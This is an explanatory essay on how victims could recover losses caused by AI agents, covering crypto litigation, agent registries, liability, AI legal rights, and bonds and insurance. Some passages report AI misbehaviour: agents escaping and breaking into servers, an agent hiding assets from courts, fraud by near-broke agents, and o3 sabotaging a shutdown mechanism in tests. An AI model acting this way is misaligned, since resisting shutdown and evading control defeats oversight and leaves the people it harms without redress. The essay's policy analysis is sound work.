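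Crypto thieves are often anonymous, so English judges let victims sue "persons unknown", but the victims must still notify the defendants. Blake Morgan's *High Court permits service by Non-Fungible Token (NFT)* reports that the English High Court allowed service by digital token in 2022, following a New York order in June of that year. Cadbury's *Served on the blockchain* describes the 2026 case *Smithers v Persons Unknown*, in which the claimants sent tokens to some addresses and transactions with a short message linking to the papers to others.

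Judges disagree about what they can order once a defendant has been served. In the High Court's *Tippawan Boonyaem v Persons Unknown* (2023), a Thai estate agent had sent about 426,000 USDT to a fake trading platform, and investigators traced most of it to wallets at several exchanges. Deputy Judge Richard Salter refused to give final judgment against the unidentified fraudsters. He compared them to hit-and-run drivers, since no one could tell whether a particular person was the one the lawsuit described. But he gave judgment against whoever controlled the wallets, because they would have to come forward to claim the coins. He compared them to squatters, who can be found in the house even if the owner doesn't know their names.

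A few months later, in *Mooij v Persons Unknown*, Judge Russen declined to follow Salter and gave a money judgment against unidentified fraudsters as well. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, he reasoned that a court with jurisdiction over defendants can decide the claim against them, even if collecting the money proves impossible. In *Tai Mo Shan*, Pelling took a view closer to Salter's, saying that judgments against unknown people are generally limited to claims for the return of property.

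On Pelling's view, a victim whose coins were stolen by an agent can sue unknown wallet holders to recover the coins, but a victim of some other kind of damage, such as destroyed records, has only a claim for damages and needs a named defendant.

The type of coin also affects what a court can order and what victims can recover. The two investors in *Smithers* had lost coins worth about £10.5 million. Mr Justice Bright accepted that bitcoin stays in separate, identifiable units until somebody spends it, so he ordered the return of the same bitcoin the fraudsters had taken. Ether and the stablecoin USDC lose their separate identity when they change hands, so for those he awarded compensation. If an agent had been the thief and only it could sign, the order to return the bitcoin would have achieved nothing, even though the victims had their strongest legal right to those coins. The USDC would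 have been easier to recover because an issuer can freeze and replace a stablecoin.

These lawsuits also need careful preparation. CMS (2025) cites one case where a judge expected the victim to make reasonable efforts to identify the fraudster first, and another where a claimant recovered assets based on mistaken tracing evidence.

Salter's reasoning assumed that some person controls each wallet. If an agent's deployer is alive but anonymous, that assumption holds and the claim can go ahead. If the deployer is dead and only the agent has the key, "the persons who control this wallet" may describe nobody. The claimant could instead define the defendants as anyone who claims to own the coins, though no English court seems to have considered this approach in a case involving an AI agent.

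A freezing order can still be useful if the agent ignores it. In England, someone who knows about the order and helps to break it can be in contempt of court. A London exchange that has received a copy would run a serious risk of contempt if it let the agent cash out.

### Could the network's developers move the coins?

Bitcoin's software requires a private key for every transfer, but the people who maintain it might be able to write an exception.

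Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had taken the keys to its bitcoin, worth about $4 billion, and sued the developers of several bitcoin networks. It argued that the developers controlled the software and so had a duty to add a patch (a small change to the code) that would move the coins to a new address. The developers replied that they were a large, changing group with no such power. They said that if they released the patch, the miners (who run the computers that confirm transactions) might refuse to use it, or the network might split in two.

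The trial judge ended the claim early because she saw no realistic chance that such a duty existed. In *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023), the Court of Appeal reversed her decision. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that developers decide which changes to accept and owners can't avoid depending on those decisions, so owners have arguably entrusted their property to the developers. The developers might then owe the owners a duty of loyalty, which could realistically include moving an owner's coins to safety after a court had decided who owned them.

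Birss stressed that he was deciding only that this argument deserved a trial, and the trial never happened. Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024) reports that Tulip gave notice in April 2024 that it was dropping the case. That spring the High Court found that Wright had not invented bitcoin, despite his long-standing claim that he had.

Even if the duty exists, it would be owed to the coins' owner. A person whose bitcoin the agent stole would qualify, and so might a trustee or receiver with legal title to the agent's wallet, but a person with an ordinary claim for damages would not.

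Getting the network to accept the patch may be harder than winning the lawsuit. This has happened once on a large scale, in 2016, after a hacker took ether worth more than $50 million from The DAO, an early investment fund. Ethereum's developers released new software that reversed the theft. Most users adopted it because the theft threatened a large part of the network, but some objected so strongly that they kept the old version running as a separate currency. Users seem unlikely to do the same for one agent's victim, and if they did, courts around the world could start sending them requests.

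### Tying each agent to a responsible person

All these methods would be easier to use if a victim could find out who launched the agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry that would make this possible. Their description is based on an August 2026 workshop with people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

Before an agent did business, its deployer would register it with an independent organisation, which would record the legal person responsible and give the agent an identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier wouldn't reveal the deployer's name to strangers, but someone the agent had harmed could get the name from the registry through a legal process. A separate profile would list which model the agent uses and what its deployer has authorised it to do. The registry would also have to track copies of the agent, since there could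 be thousands.

Checking the identifier would be optional. A website selling a $5 report might ignore it, while a bank or a company renting out AI chips could require the full profile. Hadfield and colleagues think this could start without new legislation, using technical standards that mostly exist already.

The obvious weakness is that an escaped agent doesn't have to take part. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers by exploiting software flaws, and an agent that breaks in doesn't have to identify itself. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that agents with nobody behind them might run on poorly monitored computers, and that an agent shut out of the banking system could turn to cryptocurrency. As long as identity checks are optional, an escaped agent needs only one host that doesn't require them. It could also keep using the identifier it had before it escaped, or steal another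 agent's.

A registry would help more with abandoned agents. The deployer's name is of little use if the deployer is a company that has dissolved, but an identifier could expire unless a living person or an existing company renewed it every year. If the main server companies and exchanges refused expired identifiers, an abandoned agent would gradually lose the services it needs. This would be a good way to stop the agent from causing more harm, but it would not release the coins already in its wallet.

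Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that developers train models to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised it. This might stop many agents from building up money that courts can't reach, but not an agent whose deployer had approved the wallet at launch or had trained the refusal out of an open model.

### What one victim would collect

Suppose an agent causes a $1 million loss. Only the agent has the keys to its $180,000 in a stablecoin that the issuer can freeze and its $120,000 in bitcoin. The company that deployed it has dissolved and paid its last $50,000 to its only shareholder.

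The results depend on these assumptions:

- The loss is financial. The victim can prove it, along with any fault that the tool requires, in a court with jurisdiction.
- There are no other creditors, legal costs, interest, insurance or changes in the coins' value. The developer and the server company owe nothing.
- The deployer was a Delaware corporation, and the victim sues within three years of its dissolution. It did not use the optional court procedure that can end shareholders' liability. The shareholder was not personally careless and still has the $50,000.
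- The coins belong to the dissolved company or, in the last three rows, to the trustee, the DAO company or the AIC.
- Unless the agent has already swapped the stablecoin, the issuer freezes it in time and pays its value to whomever the court names. Nobody changes bitcoin's software.
- For the victim-first deodand and the action in rem, a legislature has created a right to be paid from an agent's assets. No such right exists today.
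- The trust deed tells the trustee to compensate people the agent harms.
- Delaware has enacted its bill with a minimum of $500,000. The AIC has that sum in a bank on top of the coins, and its member adds nothing more.

The table counts only what each tool produces by itself.

| Tool | Only the agent has the keys | The agent first swaps its stablecoin for bitcoin | A person also has the bitcoin key |
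|---|---|---|---|
| People behind the agent: claim against the shareholder | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The same claim, plus a receiver for the dissolved company's coins | $230,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Traditional deodand, paid to the state | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deodand that pays the victim first | $180,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Action in rem against the coins | $180,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Purpose trust | $180,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
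| DAO company | $180,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| AIC | $680,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |

Existing law does surprisingly well here. If a court appoints a receiver for the dissolved company, the issuer can replace the frozen stablecoin with new coins for the receiver, who pays the victim. The $230,000 total is more than a victim-first deodand, an action in rem or a DAO company would produce alone. But the victim has to identify the company, prove that it was careless and sue in time. The deodand and the action in rem are for victims who can't do those things. (Someone who can do them could add the shareholder's $50,000 to any of the lower rows.)

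Without the new right, this victim would recover nothing through the action in rem, but might receive up to $180,000 through a government forfeiture case.

For the purpose trust, the last column is the realistic one, because a trustee would normally keep the keys.

The victim recovers the most from the AIC because it has an extra $500,000 in the bank. A trust or DAO company with the same bank balance would pay just as much, but only Delaware's draft requires that balance. If the agent had already spent the cash on servers, the victim would recover $180,000 from the AIC, the same as from the DAO company. Even the best result in the table leaves the victim $200,000 short.

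The situation in the middle column could arise within minutes, since an agent can swap coins at any hour without asking anyone. Receiving the token that delivers the court papers might even prompt the agent to swap them. Claimants therefore need the freeze in place before they notify the wallet. Wilden got his first freezing order in March 2026 without telling the thief that he had applied.

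## Who pays, and does liability change anyone's conduct?

If an agent causes a $1 million loss and holds $300,000, its victim will still be $700,000 short even if a court can seize everything the agent holds. A deployer who will never have to pay for the whole loss also has less reason to prevent it. Supporters of agent-run companies think that holding agents liable can make them behave better, but critics think it would mainly protect the humans who launched them.

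### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment for $100,000 the same as one for $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a company plans to launch an agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a $30,000 safety system would remove the risk. If the company would have to pay for the whole loss, going without the system costs it $100,000 on average, so it buys the system. If it has only $200,000 to lose, going without the system costs it $20,000 on average, so it saves $10,000 by taking the risk. A company saves money by buying the system only if it has more than $300,000 to lose.

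Shavell separates how carefully people do something risky from whether they do it at all. Suppose there is no safety system, and launching the agent would earn the company $50,000 but do $100,000 of harm on average. The launch would do more harm than good, but a company with $200,000 expects to pay only $20,000, so it goes ahead.

Strict liability can make a deployer with little money less careful than negligence would. Suppose the $30,000 system only halves the risk, to 5%, and the company has $400,000. The table shows what the company would pay on average, including for the system.

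| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| With the system | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Under strict liability the company skips the system, because it might have to pay for an accident even if it was careful. It buys the system under negligence, assuming a court would call skipping it careless, because a careful company owes nothing. The drawback of negligence is that victims of the accidents that still happen collect nothing from the careful company.

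Deployers who can pay may also escape liability if nobody can find them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose keeping this problem separate from insolvency, and the two need different remedies. In the original example, a rich deployer whom victims have a one-in-five chance of identifying also expects to pay only $20,000. A court could correct this by awarding five times the loss whenever a victim does find the deployer. The larger award would make no difference to a company with $200,000, which already couldn't pay the smaller one.

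### Whom does a liability shield protect?

Owners can make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. In 1960s New York, a taxi owner named Carlton split his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. One of the cabs injured John Walkovszky, who sued Carlton personally. In 1966 the state's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough to make Carlton liable. A deployer could copy this by putting each agent in its own company.

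In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that making machines legal persons would create more opportunities of this kind. They gave the example of the International Tin Council, through which a group of governments tried to control the world tin market. When the price collapsed in the 1980s, the council could not pay its debts, and the English courts gave its creditors no claim against the governments. Courts also rarely set aside an ordinary company's liability shield.

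Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also considered machines with no human behind them, and so no owner to pursue. A law could require the creator to put money in the machine's account, but that money can later leave the account. Once the account is empty, a court has no other useful punishment, since it can't jail a machine.

The case for creating a legal entity for AI agents is that going without one would be worse. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), much as Delaware's supporters do, that agents are entering the economy anyway and that victims need a named company with assets a court can reach. The company they propose, an A-corp, would have to disclose its human owners.

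They apply the same test to a bill that Argentina's government sent to its Congress on 29 May 2026. It would create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents, which would have to put "Automatizada" in their names and pay from their own assets for harm their agents do. But the bill has no registry linking agents to companies and does not require companies to disclose their owners, so victims may not know which company to sue. The three scholars call this "a label, not a leash". According to *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026), human shareholders would be optional, and President Javier Milei regards limited liability as a precondition for such companies to exist. Such a company could easily run out of assets with no one else liable for its debts, as happened with the International Tin Council.

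Disclosing an A-corp's owners doesn't require limiting their liability, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give two reasons in *How to Count AIs* for doing both. Limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps instead of releasing anonymous agents. And if an owner could not practically have prevented a particular harm, making the owner pay for it would deter nothing. They would still let courts pursue owners who left the company with too little money, and they would accept weaker limits on liability if experience showed they were needed.

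Liability can affect the decision to launch an agent, which the argument that liability deters nothing leaves out. An owner who can't monitor everything an agent does can still decide not to release it, or wait for a safer version. An owner who faces the full average cost of $100,000 won't release an agent that would earn $50,000, but the liability shield makes releasing it profitable.

There is some evidence that liability shields change how human owners behave. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel later found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies spent less on pollution controls. Factories differ from AI agents, but in both cases human managers with a budget decide how much to spend on safety.

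Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. She argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. On her view, the important question about any new entity is which human a judge could summon. Delaware's draft bill partly settles this by requiring the company's owner to keep it funded. Argentina's bill may not settle it at all if it really makes shareholders optional.

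### Can liability deter the agent itself?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that agents with something to lose would have reasons to keep the peace. They discuss future AI systems at least as capable as humans, and their main concern is preventing violent conflict rather than compensating victims.

Salib and Goldstein start with an AI system whose goals differ somewhat from its developer's. Under current law, the developer owns the system and will probably switch it off or retrain it when a better one is available. The system therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

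Threatening to punish the system adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to switch it off doesn't solve the problem either, because humans might break the promise later, and keeping it would help the system only at humans' expense.

Both humans and AI systems gain from trade. Humans might, for example, give an AI system computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. If the system could own property, make contracts and sue, it could expect many such deals, which it would lose by attacking humans. Salib and Goldstein consider these rights a precondition for imposing legal duties on AI systems, though they accept that conflict could still break out.

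Arbel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to ordinary lawsuits. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it needs money and computing power. If the company that owns these has to pay damages, the agent has less to work with, so a competent agent will avoid causing harm even if it doesn't care about the law. Agents may also want to use the courts themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sues for a refund after paying for market data it never received. An agent that relies on courts would have a reason to obey their orders.

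This argument is weaker because an agent can be judgment-proof too. Suppose a fraud gives an agent an 80% chance of earning $50,000 and a 20% chance of losing everything it has. The expected gain is $40,000. An agent with $400,000 has an expected loss of $80,000, so it doesn't commit the fraud. An agent with $100,000 has an expected loss of only $20,000, so it does. Deterrence is therefore weakest when an agent is running out of money and most needs more. Pearson reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar objection to Milei's plan, writing that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate".

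For liability to change an agent's conduct, the threat of losing property also has to be real. An agent that holds bitcoin under a key nobody else has can expect to keep it, so victims can't collect and the agent has little reason to worry about a judgment. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing resources they need, so that taking over would not be worth the risk. This would create much the same problem by law, because no court could take that property to pay a victim and the system would not have to fear losing it.

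Punishing the right agent is also difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. The same could be true of two copies of an agent. The A-corp is supposed to solve this by grouping agents with the same goals in one company. *The Static Agent Assumption* objects that the A-corp treats agents as stable and lasting. An agent that its operator updates every month, or that exists for only ten minutes, may no longer exist in the same form when damages are awarded.

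### Experiments with fines and punishments

A few experiments have tested how language models respond to penalties. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested 12 models on a purchasing task. Some prompts mentioned no fine, while others described a $2,400 fine as "unlikely but possible", a $4,800 fine as "possible" or a $7,200 fine as "likely". If those phrases mean chances of about 20%, 50% and 80%, the expected fines are $480, $2,400 and $5,760. Stating a penalty could turn a duty into a cost-benefit choice that favoured breaking the rule.

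People sometimes react the same way. In a study of Israeli nurseries, parents collected their children late more often after the nurseries began fining them for it. The result suggests that a small penalty could be worse than none for AI agents too. A penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule might still work.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated an experiment on cooperation in which players decide how many tokens to contribute and, in one version, can punish each other. The option to punish raised humans' final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. Some agents punished the most generous player from the start, and punished agents showed little sign of retaliating in the next round. The result shows that what works on people may not work on models,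 but it is a poor test of liability, which is supposed to fall on wrongdoers, because these penalties could fall on the best-behaved player.

Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch real models adapt. They also describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told they would never run again. This suggests that some models respond to threats to their survival by trying to defeat them. A deployer who wants the risk of a court judgment to deter an agent might therefore get an agent that hides its money instead.

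None of these experiments settles whether liability would deter a real agent. The purchasing test used a fine described in a prompt, and the cooperation game used tokens. A better test would give agents money that they need for later work, let them run for weeks, and sometimes take the money away when they break a rule.

### Setting money aside before launch

Whether or not agents respond to penalties, a legislature could require deployers who still control an agent to provide for its potential victims. One of the four main ways to do this is a dedicated fund like the Roman *peculium*, the money that a master let a slave manage.

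| | Who pays the victim? | Does cover last after the deployer is gone? | Does the deployer have a reason to be careful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated fund | The deployer, up to the amount in the fund | Yes, if someone other than the agent controls the money | Yes, but only to protect the fund |
| Bond | The deployer's deposit, or a company that guarantees payment | A deposit lasts until officials release it, but a guarantee may need renewing | Yes, up to the amount of the bond |
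| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, from premiums | For harm within the terms of a policy already paid for | Yes, if the insurer can check its precautions |
| Compensation fund | The industry, through a levy | Yes, as long as the industry keeps paying | Not much, unless careless companies pay more |

Roman slaves often ran farms, shops and ships with a fund, called the peculium, that legally belonged to their master. Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* describes how the jurist Gaius linked the master's liability to the authority the master had given the slave. Suppose a slave with a fund of 100 coins made a deal on his own initiative and owed 150. The seller could generally recover no more than 100. If the master had ordered the deal, or had appointed the slave to run the business involved, the master could owe the full 150.

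The cap therefore protected owners less than a modern company does. A deployer who tells an agent to run a trading business resembles the master who appointed a shop manager, and under the Roman rule would be liable in full. The peculium applied to business debts, while noxal surrender covered theft and damage.

Another advantage of the Roman fund was that many slaves hoped to buy their freedom with what they saved, so they had their own reasons not to waste the money. An AI agent may have no comparable reason.

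A modern version would also need limits on what the agent can do, because an agent with little money can still do great harm if it can borrow, trade on credit or break into computers. Digital Bytes gives the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent more than four million mistaken orders in 45 minutes in 2012, costing the firm over $460 million.

**Bonds.** A deployer could deposit money with the state before launch and get it back after proving that the agent has stopped. This suits an agent that may outlive its deployer, because the state would still hold the money. It also gives the deployer a reason to shut the agent down properly. Alternatively, the deployer could pay a fee to a surety, a company that promises to pay victims up to a fixed amount and then recovers the money from the deployer. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, the surety bears the loss, so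 it has a reason to vet the deployer first.

The right bond amount is hard to set. US oil companies have to post bonds for plugging wells on federal land, which, like AI agents, can outlast the companies responsible for them. In 2018 the bonds averaged about $2,100 per well, while plugging a well and restoring the site cost at least $20,000. But a very large bond excludes people who ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but causes about $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay for the average harm.

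Insurance avoids that problem because the deployer pays a premium based on the average loss and the insurer covers the full loss. In the original example, a fair premium for $1 million of cover would be $100,000 without the safety system. The main argument for making insurance compulsory is that a company with only $200,000 wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because $80,000 of the premium would pay for losses it could never have covered itself.

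Whether the company then takes care depends on whether the insurer can check that the safety system is there. If the insurer can check, it will charge almost nothing to cover a company that has the system, so the company will spend $30,000 on it to save $100,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the company saves $30,000 by doing without. A company with $400,000 of its own that would have bought the system without insurance then has no reason to. Shavell (2005) also concludes, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

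Insurers could probably check an agent's spending limits, its off switch and whether a human has a copy of the key to its wallet. They would find it much harder to judge whether the model might defraud someone.

Insurance can still pay victims after the deployer is gone, but only for a while. Some policies cover harm that happens while the policy is in force, even if the victim claims years later, while others cover only claims made during the policy period. In the UK, a 2010 statute lets victims claim directly from the insurer of an insolvent or dissolved company. But these policies don't cover an agent that first causes harm after the cover has lapsed. A trustee could keep paying the premiums from the agent's earnings, or server companies could refuse to host agents without current cover.

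Insurance cover for AI agents currently depends on the policy. Many older policies do not mention AI, so insurers and policyholders can disagree about whether they cover an agent's actions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a specialist policy through Lloyd's of London for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. That policy might not cover fraud by an agent that is working as well as expected.

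Liability policies also usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended. Delaware's draft bill presumes that an agent intended its acts, so the company's insurer might have an excuse not to pay.

In *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some of the harm AI causes. Several of them work for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research lab, which could gain from such a rule. They point out that many agents may run on a few companies' models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally rely on accidents being mostly independent, as car crashes are. The worst AI accidents might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than insurers may be able to cover.

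For those risks, Weil and colleagues want courts to award larger punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. A company that caused a smaller accident would then have to pay for the catastrophe it risked, while it still had money. Victorian juries did something similar when they set railway deodands far above the value of a wagon. Larger awards could make a large developer more careful but would not deter a deployer that is already broke.

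**Compensation funds.** Of the four arrangements, only an industry fund helps the victim of an anonymous deployer who never posted a bond or bought insurance. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers finance through a levy, pays people injured by uninsured or hit-and-run drivers. Shavell mentions a similar fund in New Jersey. If victims of untraceable agents lost $10 million a year and 20,000 AI businesses split the cost equally, each would owe $500 a year.

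Careful businesses would be paying for harm caused by anonymous ones, which is unfair and does nothing to discourage the people responsible. The fund could take over each victim's claim and look for the deployer itself, with more money and time than most victims have. It could also charge developers more if their models keep turning up in abandoned agents, which would give developers a reason to make such agents harder to build.
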